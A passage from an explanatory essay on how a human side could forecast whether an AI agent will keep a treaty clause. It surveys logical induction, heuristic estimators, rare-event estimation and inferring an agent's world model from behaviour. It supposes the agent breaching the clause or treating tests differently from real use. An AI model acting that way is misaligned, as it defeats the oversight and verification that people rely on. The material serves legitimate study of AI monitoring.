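These results are a reason to put a deadline in the clause. If A never halts on a request, it never outputs an action that keeps the clause, so C_n is false. But there may be no proof that C_n is false, and its probability may never reach 0. With a deadline, a finite computation settles each sentence.

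A user can also add assumptions. Dividing the price of "S and T" by the price of T, with a cap of 1, gives prices for S that form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus T, as long as T is consistent with them. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the sentences needn't be mathematical. Some could describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the camera's output would determine which are true. In principle, one market could therefore price both the output of A's code and the inspectors' findings about which computers are running it.

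### What the algorithm costs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, concedes that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that it doesn't choose what to think about, and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the speed of convergence. The longer paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

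The criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the reasoner's. To set one day's prices, the algorithm runs all the traders that have joined so far and then searches for prices by trial and error. If they trade just ten sentences and the search considers only whole cents, each sentence has 101 possible prices, which makes about 10²⁰ combinations. For each combination, the algorithm may have to check all 1,024 ways the ten sentences could be true or false. Levine describes logical induction as a precise way for a computationally bounded agent to update its confidence. That fairly describes the definition, but a government that can't afford to run A couldn't afford to run this algorithm either.

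The human side also couldn't tell the algorithm to concentrate on C. The algorithm works through its list of traders in order, and most of them trade on sentences unrelated to the treaty. Logical induction also doesn't answer Savage's question about whether further thinking is worthwhile, because it has no way to decide whether another hour of computing should go to C or to something else. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might allocate the computing time, using a partly trained logical inductor to judge which facts are related, but they call this idea speculative.

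The prices also come with no explanation. The 2017 account describes the way the algorithm updates its probabilities as "not very transparent". If the price of C fell from 0.9 to 0.6 the night before the signing, the negotiators would know only that the balance of orders from a huge number of small programs had changed.

They might also want to know what would follow if A broke the clause, so that they could prepare for it. If A will keep the clause, a breach is logically impossible. Until that is proved, the prices must still give a breach some probability, and Garrabrant and colleagues expect the answers about what would follow to be fairly reasonable, though they have no theorem showing this. In the limit a breach has probability 0, and the probabilities conditional on it needn't make sense.

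### One decision on one date

The human side has to decide about one sentence on one day. A statement such as "P_n(C_n) approaches 0.9" means that for any margin, say 0.01, the price stays within that margin of 0.9 after some day, but it doesn't specify which day.

Another theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with other computable prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. If the treaty is due for signature on day 23, a market that prices C at 0 that day satisfies the criterion just as well as one that prices it at 0.9. The criterion alone therefore doesn't restrict the probability of C on the day of signing.

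Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate how long to wait for sentences in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking its price after the days named for smaller and smaller margins. Either a proof would turn up, or the price would eventually be too low, which would show that no proof existed. This procedure would determine whether any given sentence was a theorem, which is known to be impossible for any consistent set of axioms strong enough to describe computer programs.

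The particular algorithm does better than an arbitrary logical inductor because nobody has tampered with its early prices. Its construction limits each trader's winnings. The firm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on its other traders, so a copy with weight 2^(−k−b) can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the third trader with a budget of $2, that is $96. If this trader gains 40 cents a share from a price stuck at 0.5, it can buy about 240 shares before the mistake has to end. But if the trader that recognises A's pattern is a thousand places down the list, even its one-dollar copy could win about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars before reaching its limit. The order of the list is arbitrary, so two correct versions of the algorithm could give C very different prices on the same day.

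Slow proofs lengthen the delay. Suppose the deductive process settles request n on day 2^n. The careful trader then buys its first share on day 1 and the next three on days 2, 4 and 16. The fourth share settles on day 65,536, by which time the trader has gained about $1.60, and the fifth settles on day 2^65,536. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make their own proofs easy, and that cleverer traders would exploit a mistake sooner. Even so, the harder A is to verify, the less often traders can correct the prices.

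The theorems are most informative about a method that the human side will use many times. A method that kept missing an efficiently recognisable pattern in A's behaviour would fail the criterion, whatever it predicted about C. This is a reason to prefer methods that compare many simple patterns and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will guide the choice of practical methods in this way, as Solomonoff's theory of prediction has. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, but practical methods that combine the forecasts of many models follow the same idea and often predict well.

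They also sketch a practical experiment in which one picks a narrow subject, writes a limited set of very fast traders, and uses standard optimisation methods to find prices at which the orders roughly balance. For the treaty, the subject would be A's handling of requests, and the traders would include one for each warning sign that A's engineers could think of. No theorem would guarantee the accuracy of such a market's price for C on the day of signing, so the human side would have to judge it by how well the market's earlier prices had matched what A did.

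## Estimating from the agent's code or from its past behaviour

By the day of signing, the human side has A's code and a record of what A has done so far. Some methods estimate a probability from the code by treating parts of the computation as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Others work out which future decisions would be inconsistent with A's past ones. Both kinds of method can produce an answer by a fixed date, which logical induction can't guarantee.

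### Multiplying probabilities through the code

Someone who knows the separate chances of two events, but not how they are related, can multiply the chances to estimate how often both will happen. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this default the presumption of independence. For two quantities X and Y, the estimate for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y, until someone finds a reason to think that X and Y are related.

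Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime, so x and x + 2 should both be prime about once in 85 tries. This estimate needs correcting because, for example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to one or two pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, a difference small enough to be chance.

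The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability accounts only for chance, not for a connection that nobody has noticed.

A computer program can be written out as a circuit of simple logical gates, and a forecaster can multiply probabilities through it gate by gate. Suppose a small part of A's code takes three bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if A is going to break the clause:

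- Gate a outputs 1 if z₁ or z₂ is 1.
- Gate b outputs 1 if z₂ or z₃ is 1.
- Gate c outputs 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- Gate d outputs 1 if a and c are both 1.
- Gate e outputs 1 if b and c are both 1.
- The final gate outputs 1 if d and e differ.

Gates a and b each output 1 with probability 3/4, and gate c does so with probability 1/2. Multiplying gives 3/8 for d and for e. If d and e were independent, they would differ with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. But d and e both depend on c, so they aren't independent. The forecaster can correct for this connection and then look for others:

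| Connections taken into account | Estimated probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 30/64 ≈ 0.47 |
| d and e both use c | 1/2 × 3/8 ≈ 0.19 |
| a and b also both use z₂ | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.13 |
| c = 1 also means that z₁ and z₃ differ | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.25 |

In the second row, c is 0 half the time, which makes d and e both 0. When c is 1, d and e copy a and b, which would differ with probability 3/8 if they were independent. In the third row, the output can be 1 only if z₂ is 0, and then a and b copy z₁ and z₃. The last row gives the true value, because the circuit outputs 1 on two of its eight possible inputs. Christiano and colleagues give the same first and last figures, 30/64 and 2/8, for their own example.

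The third estimate is worse than the second, although the connection it adds is real. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any method, however good. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 moves the guess to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the sum is −1 and the guess has moved away from it. They add that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A negotiator should therefore ask who chose the connections in an estimate and whether that person wanted a particular answer.

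### A best guess that arguments can change

Christiano and colleagues call a program that makes such guesses a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about that quantity, and returns a number even if the set is empty, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof before it can return a result.

Under one proposal, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. The estimator should also accept any valid proof, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence when no argument suggests a connection. These requirements exclude some natural methods. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the proven range of possible values, and A and B are two bits about which nobody can prove anything. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. These estimates add up to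 2, but exactly one of the products must be 1 and the others 0, so the estimate for their sum is 1.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all the requirements. Their best attempt lets the user choose which correlations to track, but its probability estimates are often below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it could predict that its estimates of A's breach rate were usually too low for a certain kind of code, it should already have raised them.

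C concerns one fixed input, so it involves no random bits. The human side could still run A on that input for as long as its compute allowed, record the exact values reached so far, and treat the rest as unknown bits. A logical inductor could learn to rely on such arguments after seeing them succeed many times, but a heuristic estimator should respond to a good argument immediately.

One missed connection can change the answer enormously. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, so all three hold on one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

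Suppose each of the three conditions is the failure of a safeguard in A's code, and all three safeguards consult the same list of permitted computers. A single error in the list could defeat them all. If such errors cause most of the failures, the real breach rate is close to one in a million, a trillion times the estimate of one in 10¹⁸. Before accepting that estimate, the human side would need to check what the safeguards have in common.

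### Whether every surprising behaviour has a reason

A forecast from code is most useful if A's important regularities have reasons that someone could identify. Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

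The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which the output always determines the input, that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e^(−1,024), or about 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

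According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short explanation and has two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, the checker accepts some explanation.
- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

"Fast" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. The checker may be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits, so an accepted explanation is weaker than a proof. If no errors were allowed, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and every true claim of this kind would have a short proof.

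Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose testing the idea on neural networks with random weights. They first had to find networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because a striking pattern in correlated outputs might not be a coincidence. Whether a wide network meets this condition depends on the function applied at each layer. With the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with each layer. The outputs become nearly independent if the function's average value is zero on normally distributed inputs, as with tanh or a suitably shifted ReLU.

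For these networks, the coincidence is that no input in some chosen set makes every output negative. With ten outputs, a given input has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of making them all negative. The probability that none of 20,000 inputs does so by chance is about three in a billion.

Dunbar and Aaronson would take it as evidence that rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure in a network if the conjecture is true. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and some probably exist inside AI models. A might then keep the clause on every request for no reason that a forecaster could find in its code.

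Even if the conjecture is true, somebody still has to find the explanation, so the Alignment Research Center also studies a version in which a second program tracks an AI system's training and builds the explanation as it goes. This program may use about as much computing as the training. For the treaty, A's developers would have to run it while training A, or keep a full record of the training. If they published only the finished code, the human side might lack the information needed to explain A.

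### Competing with random samples

An alternative is to run A on randomly chosen requests and count the breaches. This doesn't require understanding the code, and the errors are easy to calculate. If A keeps the clause on 90% of requests, 10,000 samples give an estimate with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a good explanation, a method that reasons from a program's structure can always estimate at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation.

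Methods that reason from a program's structure don't extrapolate from a run of successes as a statistician would. Suppose a program takes a 20-bit input, and a rough argument from its structure predicts an output of 0, but a forecaster runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average output is near 1. The Alignment Research Center wants its estimator to return 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the estimator has no argument that the other million inputs should resemble those 100. The estimate should move to 1 only when the estimator receives an explanation of why the program always outputs 1.

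The explanation doesn't have to cover every detail. Suppose a program's average output is 0.49, but a rough argument gives an estimate of 0.5. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten input bits affect the output, the estimator can instead check all 1,024 combinations of those bits, even if the program takes 100 input bits.

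By 2025 the Alignment Research Center had methods that matched sampling on several problems with random components. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes some of them, including one that estimates what share of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), then beat sampling on a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a fixed function such as ReLU to the results.

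Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks the average value at each unit. More accurate versions also track the variances and the correlations between units, and then statistics that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The error shrinks as the network gets wider, and tracking more statistics makes it shrink faster.

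Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the correct answers. For the same amount of computing, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling because its errors build up from layer to layer.

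The treaty depends more on their results for rare events. They changed the network's last step to output 1 only when a value passed a high threshold, and they gave the method about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. When an event is much rarer than one in 5,695, that many samples will usually include no examples of it, and guessing zero gives a smaller average error than sampling. The new method's error was still under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that (about two in a million). It beat every alternative they tried down to events nearly 10,000 times rarer (about two in a hundred million).

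Unlike these networks, Program A has been trained, so a few unusual connections may control its behaviour, and a method that assumes random weights could miss them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the partly trained network was no longer random. Their method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the requests a treaty partner will receive.

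There is also some evidence from language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, although the team then moved to random networks to develop the theory. ARC has since opened the problem to others through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest it runs with the competition site AIcrowd.

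The long-term aim, according to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Wu and colleagues believe that good enough methods could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without playing a game, by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy. They call this conjecture bold, and nobody can yet make such a forecast, which is the kind the human side needs for C.

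### The best guess a fast program can make

A forecaster could also let a program learn from solved examples which features of a problem matter. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) illustrates the idea with the question of whether 7614829 is prime. Checking that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the chance from about 6% to about 22%. An optimal polynomial-time estimator is a fast program that makes such guesses so well that no other fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error on problems from the same source. Under some conditions its probabilities are calibrated, so about 22% of the numbers it rates at 22% are prime. Kosoy proved that a suitable version exists for every problem of this kind if the program may contain a short string of built-in advice. If a fast procedure can generate random problems with answers that are right on average, the forecaster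 can construct the estimator by trying every program up to a certain length on the generated examples and keeping the best. Even a limit of 40 bits allows about a trillion programs. For A, the examples would be requests whose outcomes the human side already knew, so this method also depends on a record of A's behaviour.

### What past decisions rule out

Past decisions support a forecast only if the reasons behind them still apply. The networks that Ye and colleagues trained on Stockfish's games could predict its moves in new positions because the rules of chess and Stockfish's goal stayed the same. A treaty, however, may put A in a situation unlike any it has faced before.

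Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can still conclude after such a change. They assume that the agent predicts the effects of its decisions using a world model, which is a set of cause-and-effect rules, and that these predictions are correct for every decision in the environment where the agent trained. They also assume that the agent always picks the decision with the highest expected score, and that the observer can see the scores, which lie between 0 and 1.

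An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision. To rule out a decision, the observer needs another that scores higher in every world model consistent with the agent's record. If the observer can rule out all decisions but one, the agent is strongly predictable. For a choice between keeping and breaking the clause, the two definitions are equivalent.

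The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of those types, and treatment 0 works for only one of them. The AI has learned all this correctly. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure, and the problem is to predict which treatment it will choose.

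The record shows that among the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, treatment 1's cure rate is 0.5 higher than treatment 0's. This contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to the treatments once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Treatment 1 might cure all of them while treatment 0 cures none, or the reverse. Its overall advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

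Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the record equally well. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of the patients taking the drug and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. An observer who can't tell which model the AI has learned can't rule out either treatment as its choice.

The same calculation works for the treaty. Suppose the new situation is that one of the listed computers has broken down. Let p be the share of past cases in which this had already happened, and let g be how much better A scored on average in those cases by keeping the clause than by breaking it. If the observer has no other information, the bound in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* becomes

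lowest possible advantage of keeping the clause = p × g − (1 − p).

This advantage is the K − B of section 2, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. If p is 0.9 and g is 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, so the human side can rule out a breach. If p is 0.8 and g is 0.2, it could be as low as −0.04, so a breach remains possible. Since g can't exceed 1, the observer can never rule out a breach if the condition held in half of the past cases or fewer. If the condition has never occurred, the lowest value is −1, and the record gives no information about how A will choose.

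The formula also requires the observer to know how A scored after each kind of decision, so the record must include some breaches to show what A could gain from one. The human side could collect this data in trials where A sometimes had to break a harmless version of the clause, provided that A treated the trials like the real thing.

### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Bellot and colleagues also weakened their assumptions one at a time in the same medical example. If the AI's world model can differ slightly from the facts, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55.

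In the next case, the AI has its own idea of health, which might differ from the score that doctors record. The lowest value is −0.64 if the AI agrees with the doctors in at least 90% of the cases they count as successes, and −1 if nothing connects its idea of health to their score. So anyone applying this method to A needs to know roughly what A is trying to achieve, as in section 2.

Prediction is even harder if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed and the observer doesn't know how the AI will interpret the change. The observer then can't rule out any decision, however long the record. Data from the new situation can help. In one case the AI moves to older patients, and the share of patients in one blood-pressure category rises from 40% to 90%. Knowing the new share raises the lowest value for treatment 1 to −0.55, which is still too low to rule out treatment 0.

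Training in more varied environments also narrows the range. If A's developers had disconnected one of the listed computers in some training runs, and A had learned the consequences of each decision, the observer could compare the scores in those runs directly. Causal knowledge can also help, such as knowing that the breakdown affects A's score only through the amount of computing power left.

Some of A's beliefs can't be inferred from its record. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair in the AI's view if the AI believes the same person would have done just as well in another group. They proved that every possible record is consistent with the AI believing its decision is fair. Nobody could therefore check from A's decisions whether it complied with a treaty clause requiring it to regard two countries impartially, so the clause should specify actions instead.

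### Finding out what the agent believes

An observer who can change A's situation can learn more than one who only studies A's past behaviour. Levine describes a result by Richens and Everitt showing that an observer who knows an agent's goal can recover its world model from its choices. The observer varies the probability of some condition and notes the probability at which the agent changes its decision. The agent must consider the two options equally good at that point, which gives an equation for one of its beliefs.

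Suppose A wants to finish as many jobs as possible and can send each job to computer X or computer Y. X works only on days with spare electricity, and finishes 80% of its jobs on those days. Y works only on the other days. Experimenters raise the chance of spare electricity step by step, and A switches from Y to X at 20%. A expects the two computers to do equally well at that point, so 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × q, where q is the share of jobs A expects Y to finish on the days it works. This gives q = 0.2. If A always chooses optimally, experimenters can recover all the causal relationships that affect A's score by running enough experiments of this kind, except in rare special cases. If A makes small mistakes, the recovered model has small errors.

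The theorem covers only single decisions that don't alter the conditions they depend on, so it leaves out long plans. It would also leave out a treaty partner's decision to copy itself, because that would alter the partner's later circumstances. The theorem further assumes that the experimenters can change every relevant condition and that A knows about each change. Levine mentions a later result in which the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for agents that pursue goals with n steps.

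An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its world model can't determine both from behaviour alone. A might have stayed on the listed computers because a breach counts against its goal, or because it believes all the other computers are slow. The two explanations predict the same record until someone offers A a fast computer that isn't on the list.

### Choosing a method for the treaty

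The methods differ in what the forecaster has to see, how much computation they need, and what they let the forecaster predict about a situation that has never arisen.

| Method | What the forecaster must see | Main cost | A situation that has never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying probabilities through the code | The code and a list of known connections | One pass through the gates, plus the work of finding connections | Gives a number, which a missed connection can make badly wrong |
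| Estimating with an explanation of the training | The code and a record of the training | Possibly as much computing as the training | Could give a number, but no method yet works for a system like A |
| Sampling | Requests and A's responses | One run of A for each request | Gives a number only if the new situation resembles the sampled ones |
| Learning the best fast guess | Many requests with known outcomes | Testing a huge number of short programs | Gives a number, but with no guarantee outside the source of the examples |
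| Bounding A's choices from its record | A's decisions of both kinds and their scores | Little computing once the record exists | Rules nothing out unless A's training or some known cause covers it |

Some of these take too much computation to use for C itself. The human side can't run A on the treaty input even once, so any samples have to come from easier requests or from a record that A's developers kept. One pass through A's code also takes about as long as running A if "code" means every gate in the full computation. The forecaster therefore has to treat large parts of the computation, such as a safeguard or a network layer, as single units, and each grouping can hide a connection.

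The human side can use the code and the record to check each other. Suppose the estimate from the code is that A breaks the clause once in 10¹⁸ requests, but the record contains one breach in 1,000. Then the estimate has almost certainly missed a connection, and the request that led to the breach is a good place to look for it. Now suppose the record is clean, but the first part of A's run on the treaty input calls a routine that A did not use on any earlier request. The record then provides little evidence about what that routine will do, and the human side should use its remaining computing time on that part of the code.

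## Testing whether the forecasts are calibrated and informative

Whichever method the human side uses, it can test only the method before signing, and not its probability for C, because A won't have acted yet. It picks earlier requests on which it can run A in full, and the forecaster commits to a probability after seeing a small part of each run. The human side then finishes the runs and compares the forecasts with the results. This tests for calibration and resolution, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration means that about 90% of the statements given a probability of 0.9 turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. Resolution is the degree to which forecasts differ between cases that turn out differently.

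### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose 100 agents each make a promise and 90 keep it. Forecaster X gives every agent a 0.9 probability of keeping its promise. Forecaster Y gives 1.0 to 80 agents, all of whom keep their promises, and 0.5 to the other 20, of whom 10 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but X only needed to know the overall rate. X's forecasts would give a government no reason to sign an agreement with one agent rather than another.

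The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the agent keeps its word and 0 if not. A lower score means better forecasts.

X: (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.09

Y: (80 × 0² + 20 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.05

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the right probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

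p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. For a calibrated forecaster, the score is also the score of someone who always states the overall rate, minus the forecaster's resolution. Y's two groups kept their word at rates of 1.0 and 0.5, against 0.9 overall, so Y's resolution is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. X has no resolution at all.

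Poor calibration is easier to repair. Suppose forecaster Z sorts the agents into the same two groups as Y but gives them 0.6 and 0.1. Z's Brier score is 0.21, much worse than X's. But Z's record shows that the agents given 0.6 always kept their word and those given 0.1 did so half the time. Replacing Z's numbers with these observed rates produces Y's forecasts. X's forecasts can't be improved this way, because X gave the same number to the agents who kept their word and those who didn't. The human side should therefore prefer a method that separates cases well, provided it has enough past cases to correct the numbers.

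### What logical inductors guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues proved several theorems about the calibration of logical inductors. As in section 3, let C_n be the sentence that A keeps the clause on request n, and let P_n(C_n) be its price on day n. Let T_n be 1 if C_n is true and 0 if it is false. The axioms must eventually prove or refute each C_n. An efficient rule gives each day a weight w_n between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity over all days. The average error up to day n is then

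[w₁(P₁(C₁) − T₁) + … + w_n(P_n(C_n) − T_n)] / (w₁ + … + w_n).

The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem implies that this average gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. Simple Calibration applies the same idea to days on which the price lies in some range, such as 0.85 to 0.95. If there are infinitely many such days, the share of true sentences on those days keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

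The average error can return to 0 infinitely often without staying near it. Suppose requests come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A keeps the clause either on every request in a batch or on none, depending on a calculation too hard for any trader, and no outcome becomes known until the batch is over. The best anyone can do is then to set every price at 0.5. But each batch makes up about 90% of all requests so far, so when it ends, A has kept the clause on either at least 90% of requests or at most about 10%. The average error therefore swings between about −0.4 and +0.4 forever. It passes through 0 on each swing, which is enough for the theorem, but a government that checked the record at the end of a batch would find the prices badly wrong.

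Unbiasedness From Feedback removes the swings if the rule gives weight only to days far enough apart that a computation can settle each chosen sentence before the next one comes up. The average error then converges to 0. In the example, if the outcome of the first request in a batch arrived before the second request, traders would know what A would do with the rest of the batch, and the prices would move close to 0 or 1.

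These guarantees require more than X provides because, as section 3 showed, the prices have to follow any pattern that a fast program can recognise. X's forecasts for Y's 80 reliable agents are too low by 0.1 on average, and a logical inductor couldn't keep making that error forever if a fast program could pick those agents out. Forecasts that are unbiased on every recognisable group therefore also have some resolution.

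A single treaty meets neither condition. With only one case, the average error is that case's error, so a price of 0.9 for C will be off by −0.1 if C is true or +0.9 if C is false, regardless of who states it. C also settles too late, because A acts only after the human side has signed. Smaller requests can provide earlier feedback, but the theorems don't give the number needed to make the next price reliable.

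### How many clean cases are enough

Statistics does give a number for independent cases of the same kind. If A's true breach rate is r, the probability of seeing no breach in n such cases is (1 − r)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is about −r when r is small,

r ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 cases without a breach show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most about 1%. The 80 agents to whom Y gave 1.0 all kept their word, but the breach rate for agents like them could still be as high as about 3.7%, so the evidence didn't justify Y's forecast of certainty.

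If the record contains one breach, the human side needs more cases, about 474, for the same 1% bound. Even then, a 1% bound on each request gives little assurance if the treaty covers many requests. If each request had a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of getting through 1,000 independent requests without one would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To be confident that the chance of any breach in 1,000 requests is at most 1%, the human side would need a clean record of about 300,000 cases.

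Overconfidence is also hard to detect in a small record. If a forecaster gives every case a probability of 0.99 when the right figure is 0.97, there will be at most one breach in 100 cases about a fifth of the time, and the forecasts will look calibrated.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and comparable. If 300 requests all went through the same routine in A's code, and that routine either always works or always fails, they count as one case. The requests are also not comparable with the treaty request if A can tell that they are tests.

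### Expert forecasts about unproved mathematics

Mathematicians have long made the kind of forecast the human side needs, since they judge unproved statements that are already true or false. Few attach numbers to their forecasts. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton (2019) notes that there is little data on the odds experts give, apart from polls on P versus NP. P is the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most experts believe the two classes differ.

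In 2018, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a table of estimated likelihoods for open problems, in which he gave P ≠ NP 80%. He cautioned that the values weren't rigorous and that the comparison between problems mattered more. He told Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist* that his first figure was about 75%, and that he raised it after his former classmate Scott Aaronson objected. He had doubts because researchers keep finding surprisingly fast algorithms but rarely find surprising proofs that no fast algorithm exists.

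Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that a 20% probability for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". He objected that such arguments rest on selected surprises and leave out the far larger number of theorems that turned out as expected. He also wrote that no surprise since the early 1990s had been as large as the early ones.

P versus NP is still open, so nobody can score Fortnow's or Williams's forecast yet. Even a proof of the expected answer, P ≠ NP, would separate their scores only weakly. Suppose Fortnow gave P ≠ NP a probability of 99%. If P ≠ NP, his penalty is 0.0001 and Williams's is 0.04. If P = NP, the penalties are about 0.98 and 0.64.

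Williams's probabilities can still be checked for consistency with each other. EXP and NEXP are the exponential-time counterparts of P and NP, and coNEXP consists of the NEXP problems with the yes and no answers swapped. If NEXP differs from coNEXP, it also differs from EXP, because an exponential-time program can reverse its answer. If NEXP differs from EXP, then P differs from NP. Williams gave a 20% chance that NEXP differs from coNEXP, 45% that NEXP differs from EXP, and 80% that P differs from NP. Fortnow found the 20% hard to believe, but it is consistent with the other two because Williams never gave a statement a higher probability than one it implies.

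### What 2026 settled

Williams had better support for a different prediction. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some base b above 1, perhaps 1.1, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least b^n steps. The strong version (SETH) allows longer conditions and holds that for every b below 2, even 1.999, there is a condition length at which no algorithm solves the problem in b^n steps.

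*Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) described both hypotheses as "widely believed to hold". Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, told an audience that he believed SETH was false and that this was a minority opinion. He explained to Peterman that related problems already had shortcuts. One is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n numbers add up to a target. Trying every subset of 40 numbers means computing about a trillion sums. But one can split the numbers into two halves, list about a million sums for each half, sort the lists and look for one sum from each that together make the target. Williams saw no reason satisfiability should be different.

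In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n for every fixed length of condition. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this refutes both ETH and SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

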